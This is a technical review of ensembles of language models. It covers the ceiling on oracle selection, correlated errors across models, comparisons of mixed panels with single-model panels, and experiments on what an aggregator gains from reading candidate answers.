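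In two hypothetical cases, three models are each wrong half the time. In the first case, the number of wrong models on any question is always even (zero or two), and in the second it is always odd (one or three). Within each case, all the possible patterns of right and wrong answers are equally likely.

| | Even world | Odd world |
|---|---|---|
| No model wrong | 1/4 | 0 |
| Exactly one wrong | 0 | 3/4 |
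| Exactly two wrong | 3/4 | 0 |
| All three wrong (β) | 0 | 1/4 |
| Ceiling for selection | 100% | 75% |
| Majority vote on yes-or-no questions | 25% | 75% |

In both worlds, any two models fail together on a quarter of the questions, as independence predicts for models that are each wrong half the time, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet β is 0 in one world and 1/4 in the other, a difference that comparing the models in pairs could not reveal. The last row shows that the panel with the higher ceiling has the worse majority vote, because its right answer is so often in the minority.

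### Chen's measurements

Real models do not follow parity rules, so only data can show how far correlations mislead in practice. Chen collected one answer per question from each of up to 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Test | Models | Questions | Best model | β | Largest gain from selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of four easier tests | 15 | 480 | 92.3% | 3.3% | 4.4 points |
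| MMLU-Pro | 15 | 200 | 85.0% | 3.0% | 12.0 points |
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 5.2% | 11.2 points |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 7.9% | 9.6 points |
| GPQA Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 0% | 15.4 points |

For MATH-500, Chen compared β with the prediction of a standard statistical model, the single-factor Gaussian copula. It assumes that each model's result on a question depends on a hidden difficulty that affects all models alike and on that model's own luck, with the strength of the shared part set by the pairwise correlations. It predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of questions. The true figure was about 2.5 times as high (90% interval for the ratio: 1.7 to 3.4). Giving every pair of models its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%.

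Chen's explanation is that there is a core of questions every model gets wrong. Suppose these make up 5% of questions, and each model independently gets 20% of the rest wrong. With m models, the share of questions they all get wrong, β, is 5% + 95% × 0.2^m. That is 5.8% for three models and 5.0% for ten, and adding more makes almost no difference. Under the copula, β would keep falling towards zero as the panel grew. The measured excess fits Chen's explanation, since it was absent for pairs and rose steadily with the size of the panel.

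But the MATH-500 figure rests on only 17 questions, and some of them may not be real failures. The best of Chen's 67 models scored 83.6%. Liu, using a different grader, got 95.2% from a majority vote over 12 samples of one open model, Qwen3-235B, and at least one of the 12 was right on all but seven of the 500 problems (98.6%). Qwen3-235B therefore solved at least ten of Chen's 17 questions at least once, even though a version of it was in Chen's pool. Repeated sampling may account for part of the difference. Grading may account for more, because the results don't distinguish a question on which the grader rejects the correct answer from one that no model can solve. Liu found two such grading errors among six GPQA questions on which four models agreed on an answer that was marked wrong. Both answers were right but in an unexpected format. On a third question, the models gave an energy per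 mole where the answer key had it per gram.

This objection applies less to the programming result, because Chen kept only problems whose reference solution passed the grader. The excess there was about threefold, but it was based on only five questions.

The format of the questions has a large effect on β. Chen removed the options from the GPQA Diamond questions and had 18 models answer in their own words, with a panel of five LLM judges comparing the answers to the key. On the 79 questions with complete results, β was 12.7%, whereas the multiple-choice version had no questions that every model got wrong. β falls to 3.8% if one judge's approval is enough for an answer to count as correct, and rises to 24.1% if all five must approve.

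Guessing probably explains much of the contrast. If 18 models guess blindly among four options, at least one is right 99.4% of the time, and an oracle selector picks that lucky guess. With 15 models and ten options, at least one is still right 79% of the time. The 12-point gain available on MMLU-Pro therefore includes some answers that were right only by chance, which no realistic selector could pick out.

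Routers did far worse than the oracle. On the mix of easier tests, where 4.4 points were available, Chen trained a simple router to choose a model from the question's wording, and it captured 9% of the available gain. Two more elaborate trained routers did worse than always using the best model. GPT-5-mini, given a summary of each model's strengths and asked to choose, picked the overall best model every time. Chen concludes that a question's wording is little help in predicting which model will get it right. That may well be right, but the simple router's confidence interval runs from −67% to 50% of the gain, so the test cannot rule out a moderately useful router. On MMLU-Pro, where 12 points were available, routing did worse than always using the best model. Chen trained no router for the 67-model pool or for GPQA Diamond.

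### A bound on β from a small sample

With so few all-wrong questions, an estimate of β needs an error margin. Chen uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes directly from the binomial distribution and works for small counts. For 17 all-wrong questions out of 330, the 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A sample of 330 would contain 17 or more such questions only 2.5% of the time if β were 3.0%, and 17 or fewer only 2.5% of the time if β were 8.1%.

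The lower end gives a cautious limit on what selection could achieve. With β at 3.0%, a perfect selector would score 97.0%, which is 13.4 points above the best model's 83.6%. If a router would cost more than 13.4 points of accuracy are worth, it is not worth building. (The 83.6% is an estimate too, and a careful user would put a margin on it as well.)

When the sample contains no all-wrong questions, the upper end solves (1 − β)^n = 0.025, which gives 2.8% for the 130 multiple-choice GPQA questions. The lower end is then zero, so the data do not rule out a perfect score for the selector. The method needs an answer key, and its results apply only to questions like those in the sample.

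### How alike the errors are

Models do not fail independently, so β shrinks more slowly as a panel grows than it would if they did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after allowing for those factors, so a panel of the best models from rival companies is less varied than it looks.

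Sometimes nearly all models give the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models tested got 160 of the more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro wrong (about 1.3%). On one of those questions all 37 picked the same wrong option, and on six others 36 of them did.

Using different models still helps more than resampling one. Liu measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models in the Qwen family and 0.47 between models from different families. Most of the drop comes from switching to another model in the same family, and switching to a different family adds only a little.

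*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives what correlation costs a majority vote. Under the same hidden-difficulty assumption as the copula, the error rate of an ever larger panel of equally good models levels off at

```
error floor = Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √ρ )
```

where a is each model's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores that decide whether each model is right, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 80% models with ρ = 0.5 the floor is 11.7%. Any number of them would score at most 88.3%, less than three independent models of the same accuracy.

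This suggests that a mixed panel should beat repeated samples from one model, provided its members are about equally good. Chen tested the prediction on MMLU-Pro with six models that scored between 74% and 86.5%. Their errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated samples from the best model. When each side combined three answers, the mixed panel scored 2.7 points higher on average over 60 random splits of the data, and it scored higher in all 60. Chen also reports a gain of 5.5 points from one favourable split. Another way of combining the answers gave a smaller gain that was not statistically significant. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more alike, the mixed panel's advantage was 2.0 points, which was also not significant.

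Liu's results are similarly uneven. At matched accuracy, combining different models beat resampling one model by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the difference ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points. Combining different models probably helps when they are equally good, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The members of real panels are seldom equally good. Across all 455 trios from Chen's 15-model pool, voting scored an average of 10 points below the trio's best member on MMLU-Pro.

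### What classical ensemble theory adds

The idea that disagreement is valuable has an exact form for numerical predictions. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, studied ensembles that average their members' outputs, and defined the ambiguity as the spread of the members around that average. The squared error then splits into two parts:

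```
error of the average = average error of the members − ambiguity
```

If the true value is 10 and two models predict 8 and 14, their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. Their mean prediction is 11. Each prediction is 3 away from that mean, so the ambiguity is 3² = 9, and the squared error of the mean is 10 − 9 = 1, lower than either model's. Since the ambiguity is never negative, the squared error of the mean can never exceed the models' average squared error, but it can exceed that of the best model. If the models had predicted 10 and 14, their mean of 12 would have had a squared error of 4, while the better model's would have been zero.

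This decomposition does not carry over directly to language models, because essays and multiple-choice letters cannot be averaged. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends it to many other measures of error, but each has its own rule for combining predictions. *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (Kim, 2026) studies aggregators that write new answers and uses the classical results only as motivation.

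For right-or-wrong answers, the link between diversity and accuracy is looser. If three models are each right on two-thirds of questions and their errors are independent, the majority is right 74% of the time. If each is wrong on a different third, the majority is always right. If they always fail two at a time, the majority is right only half the time. In *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues made the general point that dependent classifiers can vote much more accurately than independent ones if the dependence is of the right kind.

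Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten statistics for measuring diversity and found that their relationship to ensemble accuracy was weak and inconsistent on real problems. Kim's audit of language models shows one reason. One diversity measure counts the questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, and this count mostly reflects how bad the models are. Across trios of models, its rank correlation with average error was 0.99.

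A better-known argument for diversity comes from the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page. In their 2004 theorem, a randomly chosen group of problem solvers outperforms a group of the individually best ones under certain conditions. The solvers work in turn, each improving on the solution the previous one left. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem's assumptions nearly contain its conclusion. The "best" group ends up as copies of a single solver, and the conditions guarantee that some solver in the pool can improve any imperfect solution.

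For language models, those conditions assume most of what is in doubt. They rule out questions that no solver can answer, and they require every solver to recognise a better solution when it sees one. An aggregator cannot rely on being able to do that. The 15 models in the Colombian study had a 98.4% chance of having the right answer among them, yet their vote was still less accurate than their best member. The theorem does allow for one solver building on another's unfinished work, which a vote does not.

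### How synthesis can pass the ceiling

The subtitle of Chen's paper extends the ceiling to Mixture-of-Agents, but the proof covers only systems whose output is one of the members' answers. Synthesis can exceed the ceiling by producing an answer that no member proposed. For example, one candidate may set up a problem correctly but make an arithmetic error, while another sets it up incorrectly but does the arithmetic correctly. A model that reads both could reach the right answer even though both candidates are wrong.

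An aggregator can also lose right answers that a perfect selector would have kept. Let k be the share of questions with at least one right candidate on which the final answer is right, and w the share of all-wrong questions on which it is right. Then

```
accuracy = (1 − β)·k + β·w
```

and synthesis beats the oracle selector only if β·w is greater than (1 − β)·(1 − k). With β at 5.2%, an aggregator that solved half of the all-wrong questions would gain 2.6 points. It would lose them all if it spoiled more than 2.7% of the remaining questions. When β is 12.7%, as on free-response GPQA, the same aggregator could spoil up to 7.3%. Synthesis thus has the most room on hard, open-ended questions where whole panels fail, and very little on tests where some member is nearly always right.

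An aggregator beats the best model if its accuracy is above 1 − e, which is much easier than passing the oracle's score. It may reach that accuracy by recognising good answers more reliably than a vote does.

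## Controlled comparisons of mixed panels and single-model panels

An aggregator that reads whole answers might benefit more from a mixed panel than a vote does. To test whether mixing itself helps, an experimenter has to fix the aggregator and the number of candidates, and change only which models write the candidates. The mixed panel did better in Wang and colleagues' 2024 test of this kind, but the single-model panel did not use their best proposer, and the result changes when it does.

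### Six samples from the strongest model

In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) reran the 2024 experiment with six samples from WizardLM, the strongest of the six open models. They kept the original prompt, the temperature of 0.7 and Qwen1.5-110B as aggregator. This single-model panel scored 65.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 59.1% for a panel with one answer from each model. Both systems make seven calls. The single-model system roughly matched the full three-layer system from 2024, which makes thirteen calls.

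The 2024 tables show a gap of only 2.5 points in nearly the same comparison. The same type of panel came out ahead, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. On MT-Bench, the single-model panel led by only 0.07, less than the spread between repeated runs of the original system.

This version of Self-MoA still uses two models. WizardLM wrote the candidates and Qwen1.5-110B wrote the answer, and together they scored 12.6 points more than WizardLM alone. The gains were smaller when Li and colleagues used one model for both jobs. With four samples each, the scores of two preference-tuned versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B rose from 76.7% to 78.5% and from 72.4% to 75.0%. Those models started from much higher scores, so the comparison is loose, but some of the larger gain with WizardLM may come from pairing a good proposer with a different model that aggregates well.

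### Three specialists

Li and colleagues then used tests with answer keys and three small models with different strengths: Qwen2-7B for general knowledge, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite for code and Qwen2-Math-7B for mathematics. The tests were a corrected subset of MMLU, the competition problems in MATH, and CRUX, which asks for the input or output of short Python functions. Every panel had six candidates, and they tried 13 ways of dividing the six places among the models. Qwen2-7B was the aggregator unless otherwise noted in the table.

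| System | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model for the task, alone | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Two samples from each model | 67.9% | 42.9% | 64.4% |
| Best of the 13 mixtures on that test | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Six samples from the best model | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |
| Best model as proposer and aggregator | 69.0% | 52.6% | 69.8% |

Six samples from the best model beat every mixture on every test, but only CRUX shows a large advantage. The margin on MMLU is about three questions out of 3,000. On MATH, the aggregator's answers were worse than the mathematics model's own. When that model did the aggregating itself, the gain was 0.2 points, although its short context window limited it to three shortened candidates.

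The mixtures were also at a disadvantage because, on each task, the other two models scored between 5 and 22 points below the specialist. Each place given to one of them considerably lowered the quality of the panel.

### The trade-off between quality and diversity

To measure that cost, Li and colleagues varied the sampling temperature as well as the mixture, which gave about 70 panels per test. They defined a panel's quality as the average accuracy of its six proposers. For diversity they used the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different answers a set contains:

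```
Vendi score = exp( −Σ λ_i · ln λ_i )
```

The λ_i are the eigenvalues of the matrix of pairwise similarities between the answers, divided by the number of answers. Six identical answers score 1, and six answers with nothing in common score 6. Three copies of one answer and three of an unrelated one give two nonzero eigenvalues, both 1/2, so they score 2.

They then fitted a straight-line model to the results:

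```
ensemble score = a · quality + b · diversity + c
```

Quality and diversity are in standard deviations, so that a and b are comparable.

| Test | Quality (a) | Diversity (b) | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.6 | 1.8 | 77% |
| CRUX | 4.5 | 1.4 | 69% |
| MATH | 4.7 | 2.8 | 76% |

On MATH, a panel one standard deviation higher in quality scored 4.7 points more at the same diversity, and a panel one standard deviation higher in diversity scored 2.8 points more at the same quality. Diversity helped on all three tests, but in this pool of models, increasing it usually lowered quality enough to outweigh the benefit.

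Quality may not have the larger coefficient in other pools. The standard deviation of quality was large here because the specialists were so unequal. It would be small among models of similar quality, and diversity could easily have the larger coefficient.

In the same regression, a quality measure that gives more weight to the stronger proposers explained more of the variance on MMLU (88%) and CRUX (75%) but less on MATH (72%). Li and colleagues suspect that MATH differs because Qwen2-7B, the aggregator, is much weaker at mathematics than the specialist whose answers it received.

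*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports a similar drop in accuracy from weak proposers on MMLU-Pro. Three 70-billion-parameter proposers scored 70.1% in a two-layer stack. A four-layer stack that combined those three with two 8-billion-parameter models scored 67.5%, despite the extra compute. In a four-layer stack of five models, 70-billion-parameter proposers with an 8-billion-parameter aggregator scored 69.6%, while 8-billion-parameter proposers with a 70-billion-parameter aggregator scored 52.9%. The proposers write 15 of the 16 answers in such a stack, so replacing them changes almost the whole system.

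### When the best model is unknown

Choosing the best model for each task requires knowing which task a question belongs to. Li and colleagues simulated not knowing this by averaging scores over the three tests, as if questions from all of them arrived unlabelled. The best single-model panel, six samples from the coding model, scored 59.69%. Two mixtures of the coding and mathematics models scored slightly higher, at 59.86% and 60.04%. Their leads grew from 0.17 and 0.35 points to 0.6 and 0.7 points when Li and colleagues reweighted the tests so that CRUX didn't dominate the average. The other 11 mixtures scored lower than the coding model's panel under both weightings.

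Choosing the right specialist for each test scored 62.7%, so knowing the task added about 3 points, far more than mixing models did. A deployed system would need a router to achieve this gain. A router could probably tell mathematics from code easily, but Chen's routers did badly at the harder task of predicting which general-purpose model would answer a particular question correctly.

Mixing models also hedges against picking the wrong one. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B were almost tied on MMLU, at 66.4% and 66.2%. With Qwen2-7B as the aggregator, six Llama samples scored 71.3%, six Qwen samples scored 69.0%, and three of each scored 70.7%. The mixed panel was 0.6 points below the better single-model panel and 1.7 points above the worse one. The models' individual scores gave little indication that their single-model panels would differ this much.

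Adding a second model helped more once further samples from the first provided little new information. After aggregating 30 samples from Qwen2-7B in sequence, Li and colleagues added Llama-3.1-8B, which raised the score by about 2 points. Adding the coding model instead, which was 5 points weaker than Qwen2-7B on MMLU, lowered the score by more than 1.5 points.

### Choosing members to suit the aggregator

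A developer could choose a panel by testing combinations of models instead of ranking models by accuracy or by how much they disagree. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) construct an example in which the two methods can choose different panels. The correct answer is 0 if the sum of three bits is even and 1 if it is odd. The aggregator knows one bit, and proposers A and B each report one of the others. A and B are each right only half the time and agree with each other 90% of the time, so they look useless and redundant, but an aggregator that reads both is always right. Proposers C and D are each right 80% of the time and disagree with each other more often than A and B do, but an aggregator that reads both is right only 80% of the time.

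Zhang and colleagues admit that the example is artificial, but the same idea gives a practical search method. They took eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several open models, and gave each five prompts, for 40 possible proposers. They then used 400 labelled questions to pick five. Their main method, model-first greedy, fills the panel one place at a time. For each place, it tries every model, runs the aggregator on the labelled questions, and keeps the model that gives the highest accuracy, with its best prompt. This takes 8 × 400 × 5 = 16,000 aggregator calls. A second method uses only 1,200 calls to measure how often the aggregator is right for each number of correct candidates, from zero to five. It then chooses the panel with the highest expected accuracy.

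The tests were competition mathematics problems converted to five-option questions, CLadder's yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, and MMLU-Pro. The aggregator was either Aya, which is weak on these tests, or AceReason, which is stronger.

| Panel | Mathematics, Aya | CLadder, AceReason | MMLU-Pro, AceReason | MMLU-Pro, Aya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model with five prompts | 34.9% | 78.6% | 72.2% | 52.4% |
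| Best prompt from each of eight models | 58.0% | 75.7% | 73.7% | 44.8% |
| Five chosen by model-first greedy | 65.4% | 81.2% | 73.8% | 50.2% |
| Five chosen by the cheaper method | 60.7% | 75.2% | 76.5% | 48.7% |
| Weighted vote of all 40, no aggregator | 64.4% | 81.4% | 76.2% | 76.2% |

Model-first greedy beat the single-model panel in three of the four settings and lost to it in the fourth. On MMLU-Pro, changing only the aggregator reversed the order of the first two rows. The weighted vote did about as well as the best chosen panel in the first three columns and far better in the last, but it needs 40 answers to every question. The main benefit of choosing a panel is therefore that later questions need only six calls each.

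The 30-point gap in mathematics is hard to trust. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model on this task, was right 46–50% of the time on its own, so Aya must have discarded many correct answers to score 34.9%. Zhang and colleagues also say the best-model panel's score does not depend on panel size, but an appendix table for four-member panels lists it as 76.6% in the same setting.

The CLadder result is more direct evidence on whether weaker answers help. The greedy method chose only Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which scored between 68% and 75% alone, and the aggregator scored 69–73% alone. Together they reached 81.2%, slightly above QwQ-32B, the strongest model in the pool, which scored 78–80%. When the same aggregator read five QwQ answers instead, it scored only 78.6%. This is good evidence that the most accurate models need not be the best proposers for a particular aggregator. It does not show how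 the aggregator improved, because no baseline had it solve the questions from scratch under the same prompt.

### Mixed panels that vote or debate

Other recent evidence for mixing comes from systems without an aggregator. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on seven reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, with 2 to 16 agents that either voted or debated for four rounds. Their main result is that two varied agents can match sixteen identical ones. In voting, two agents with different models and personas, such as "careful logician", averaged 67.7%, against 65.3% for sixteen copies of one model with no persona.

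The 65.3% is an average over the three models, so it understates what a developer could get by choosing the best one. The pair also benefited from personas. Without them, a mixed panel needed four agents to pass the same score. Personas alone raised the best voting score only from 65.5% to 66.0%, while mixing models alone raised it to 71.5% and doing both raised it to 76.9%.

Yang and colleagues also report each model's results separately on one benchmark, Formal Logic, so the mixed team can be compared with the best single-model team of each size. In voting without personas, the mixed team's lead ranged from 0 to 5.6 points. With personas, it ranged from −1.6 to 4.0 points. The scores are multiples of 1/126, which suggests the test had 126 questions, so a 4-point lead is five questions. In debate with personas, the mixed team led by up to 14.3 points, but the single-model teams scored poorly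 in debate. Sixteen Llama agents that voted without debating scored 54.8%, the same as the best mixed team in debate.

To explain the gains, Yang and colleagues count "effective channels" in the agents' reasoning, using a measure mathematically identical to the Vendi score. Higher counts went with higher accuracy across their experiments, but a larger increase in the count did not always mean a larger gain in accuracy. On ARC, a set of school science questions, personas raised the count by 0.15 and voting accuracy by 0.2 points, while mixing models raised the count by only 0.04 but accuracy by 2.5 points. Personas probably changed the agents' wording more than their errors.

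Diversity among correct answers predicted accuracy much better than overall diversity did. Part of that relationship is built in, because a team with more correct agents has more correct answers to count.

*Mixture-of-Models* (Pecerskis and Smirnovs, 2026) compared mixed and single-model panels on AIME 2025. In its system, three models read one another's proposals, revise them and vote for a proposal other than their own. A mixed panel of small models scored 82.5% in its best round, against 72.4% for three copies of Qwen3-8B. With larger models, the mixed panel scored 91.1% and the single-model panel 88.9%, a difference of less than one problem in 30. The paper describes the copied models as the best performers, but its own tables show OpenAI's GPT-OSS models scoring higher alone in both groups, so the comparison has the same weakness as the 2024 one.

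### The selection bottleneck

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, argue that the value of diversity depends on how the system chooses its final answer. Let M be the average quality of a mixed team's answers, O the average quality of its best answer to each question, and B the average quality of the best single model. A selector has skill s, where 0 means choosing at random and 1 means always finding the best answer. Their model is

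```
quality of the chosen answer = s·O + (1 − s)·M
mixing helps if s > (B − M) / (O − M)
```

If the team averages 6 out of 10, its best answers average 8 and the best model averages 7, the threshold is (7 − 6)/(8 − 6) = 0.5, so the selector has to close more than half of the gap between random and perfect choice for the team to beat the best model. This calculation assumes that repeated samples from one model are interchangeable, so even a perfect selector gains nothing from them. It also treats synthesis as a selector with no skill.

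Maryanskyy and colleagues tested this on 42 open-ended tasks, from debugging to fiction and policy, and compared each system with one answer from Claude Opus. Three smaller models acted as judges, both selecting the winning answers and scoring them, so the researchers repeated the scoring with independent judges.

| Team | Final answer | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
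| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges select | 81.0% | 61.1% |
| Opus three times | Judges select | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Haiku | Judges select | 92.9% | 72.6% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Members vote | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Synthesis | 17.9% | 31.2% |

The independent judges gave nearly the same ranking, but the mixed team's lead over Opus was about two-thirds smaller. Synthesis lost to a single Opus answer under both sets of judges. However, Claude Sonnet wrote the synthesised answers in a single pass, and it is smaller than Opus and weaker than the three models whose work it rewrote. The loss may therefore be due more to the choice of aggregator than to synthesis itself.

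The evidence on mixing also has gaps. GPT-5.4 and Gemini have no solo scores, so the selectors may simply have preferred one of them to Opus. The team with Haiku, Anthropic's small model, did best, but Haiku replaced GPT-5.4, so the effect of adding Haiku can't be separated from the effect of removing GPT-5.4. Maryanskyy and colleagues also didn't test synthesis from three Opus answers, so their experiment does not show whether Self-MoA would have beaten a mixed panel.

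*The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) varied both the mix of models in a panel and how the panel produced its final answer. The panels used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, either mixed or all the same model. The final answer was either a synthesis of the candidates or the candidate with the highest score. A program scored every solution, which avoided the problem of unreliable judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, mixing models raised the score by 0.188, while using synthesis instead of selection made almost no difference.

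That experiment covered only three optimisation tasks, and nearly all of the gain came from one of them, a problem named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. On that task, GPT-4o gave the same simple answer every time and scored 0.71, while the other two models scored below 0.15. Without it, the benefit of mixing fell to 0.014, with a confidence interval that included zero. The mixed panel won because it included GPT-4o, the right model for that task, but so would a single-model panel of GPT-4o.

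### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of model for the single-model panel. Yang and colleagues' main comparison used an average model, and Pecerskis and Smirnovs used one that was not the best, both of which favour mixing. Li and colleagues used the best model for each known task, which favours the single-model panel. The same choice explains the original conflict between Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues. Both teams used synthesis with the same aggregator, which counts against Maryanskyy and colleagues' view that the conflict arose from the quality of selection.

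Differences in model quality explain much of the remaining variation in results. Mixing did badly when the added models were much weaker and better when they were similar in quality, as with Llama and Qwen after 30 samples. Chen's vote on MMLU-Pro fits this pattern, since a panel of roughly equal models gained 2.7 points over repeated samples. However, equal accuracy is not enough if the models make the same mistakes. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that mixed teams still amplified particular code vulnerabilities, spread bias in hiring decisions and widened gaps between disciplines in peer review, much as single-model teams did.

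Mixed panels help more when the tasks are more varied, because no single model is best at all of them. They also benefit from a reliable check on the answers, which lets the system discard a weak model's failures and keep its occasional success. Without such a check, the aggregator has to recognise good answers itself, and Aya's results on MMLU-Pro show that this can fail badly. Yang and colleagues found that single-model teams stopped improving at about four agents and mixed teams at about eight, so a comparison with few samples may miss some of the value of a second model.

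Studies still conflict on whether synthesis works better than selection. Li and colleagues also had the AlpacaEval aggregator select the response most consistent with the others, instead of synthesizing them. Selection scored 5.3 points lower than synthesis with the mixed panel and 5.5 points lower with the single-model panel. Maryanskyy and colleagues found selection far better, and Ann and colleagues found little difference. These experiments used different aggregators, selectors and scoring methods, so they do not show why the results differ.

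Researchers also disagree about the value of repeated samples. Maryanskyy and colleagues treat them as interchangeable, and their independent judges called all 756 comparisons involving the Opus-only team a tie. One of those judges called a tie in 99.6% of all its comparisons, so poor judging may explain some of these ties. Li and colleagues' single-model panels did gain from repeated samples, including on tests with answer keys, but those models had 7 to 16 billion parameters. That leaves open whether samples from a frontier model differ enough to be worth combining, and open-ended tasks are a poor way to test this when the judges call most comparisons ties.

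## Experiments on what an aggregator gains from other answers

Comparing panels shows which answers help an aggregator most, but not why they help. The reason is not obvious if, as was claimed in 2024, a model improves even after reading answers worse than its own. There are at least five possible explanations, and they predict different results.

| Explanation | Where the right answer comes from | What it predicts |
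|---|---|---|
| Another attempt | The aggregator solves the problem itself on a further try | It does equally well with nothing to read |
| Picking | It recognises a correct candidate | It gains only when some candidate is right, but one is enough |
| Joining | It combines correct parts of wrong answers | It beats a fresh solve when every candidate is wrong, provided it can see the reasoning |
| Counting | It trusts an answer that several candidates share | It gains when the right answer is common, and copies of one answer sway it |
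| Error patterns | It allows for a model's characteristic mistakes | An inaccurate model can help, but only if the aggregator knows its record |

Several of these mechanisms can operate at once. Only another attempt and joining can beat an oracle selector, since picking and counting select from existing answers. If another attempt explains the gain, all of it comes from the extra call and the weaker models are irrelevant.

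### Solving again with nothing to read

Farmanfarmaian's *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, from August 2026, separates what an aggregator gains by attempting the problem again from its other gains. The experiment used one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the 60 problems of two 2025 mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT. The model first wrote 24 solutions to each problem. Farmanfarmaian then built 472 sets of four candidate solutions, choosing how many in each set were right.

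For every set, the same model answered once after reading the four solutions, once after reading only their final answers, and once when given only the problem (the fresh solve). The table also shows a plurality vote over the four candidates, which needs no further model calls.

| Right candidates in the set | Aggregation | Final answers only | Fresh solve | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 18.6% | 27.7% | 0% |
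| Exactly one | 67.2% | 53.9% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 71.0% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

(The fresh solve's accuracy rises down the table because easier problems have more right candidates.)

When all four candidates were wrong, the aggregator still found the right answer 15.5% of the time. In the control, where the same model had no candidates to read, it was right nearly twice as often, so the 15.5% is not good evidence that the aggregator joined useful steps from the candidates. It may have done so on a few problems, but the wrong candidates misled it on more.

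This result was narrowly significant (adjusted p-value 0.0236, threshold 0.025) and rests on about 20 problems where the two methods differed. A rerun with new responses to the same sets gave a similar loss of 11.8 or 15.9 points, depending on the scoring rule.

The loss came on problems the model could solve. Where at least one of the 24 original solutions was right, wrong candidates cut accuracy from 52.8% to 33.3% on AIME and from 36.5% to 7.7% on HMMT. Joining achieved very little where all 24 were wrong, which is where it would have been most valuable. Neither method solved any of these problems on AIME. On HMMT, aggregation was right on six of the 60 sets and the fresh solve on four.

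One likely reason for the loss is that the aggregator mostly stops solving the problem itself. Given four wrong candidates, it wrote 1,737 tokens on average, compared with 8,310 for a fresh solve. On AIME, 84.5% of its wrong answers matched one of the candidates' answers. Some would have matched anyway, because the model tends to repeat its own mistakes, but only 37.1% of the wrong answers from fresh solves did.

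Farmanfarmaian also tried off-topic candidates, which were solutions to other problems, matched for length. Accuracy fell to 12.7%, compared with 17.3% for relevant wrong candidates and 29.1% for a fresh solve in the same rerun. Of the 192 wrong outputs, 104 repeated an answer from one of those other problems. The difference between relevant and off-topic candidates was within the margin of error, so the harm does not seem to require a persuasive wrong argument about the problem at hand, and a long prompt full of finished solutions may be enough to cause it.

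The model can combine parts of a solution from different candidates when those parts are easy to find. Farmanfarmaian constructed a task in which the right answer was the sum of two numbers, and two wrong candidates each supplied one of them. Aggregation scored 76.7%, while the fresh solve and the answers-only condition both scored zero. Partial progress on a competition problem is rarely this easy to identify or combine.

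When two or more candidates were right, reading them raised accuracy by 29 points over a fresh solve. Counting the candidates' answers is enough to explain that gain. The vote scored even higher, although only 14 problems separated the two methods and the difference was not significant. The candidates' reasoning added no measurable benefit. Full solutions beat bare answers by 17.7 points in the table, but the scoring rule took the first answer in each response, which was sometimes an intermediate value. When Farmanfarmaian scored the last answer in the rerun instead, the lead fell from 16.1 points to 0.8.

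Sets with exactly one right candidate are the best test of whether an aggregator can pick out the right answer, because a vote is nearly useless there. On these sets, aggregation beat solving the problem from scratch by 24 points on average, but a statistical test based on how many problems favour each method was inconclusive (p = 0.076).

Whether aggregation helps overall depends on how often each case arises, which can't be determined from these constructed sets. As a rough guide, if sets with one right candidate are left out, the 12.3-point loss and the 29-point gain cancel out when about 30% of the remaining sets have several right candidates. Below that share, the model would score higher by ignoring the panel and trying again.

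The experiment covers one 4-billion-parameter model, one subject and a single pass. Each candidate ends at its first stated answer, which removes any later self-correction. Larger models may read wrong work more critically, and Farmanfarmaian cites an earlier study in which the benefit of refining candidates grew with model size. Results from a version of the 4B model trained for reasoning don't settle this, because the model was so accurate that only three problems yielded sets of four wrong candidates.

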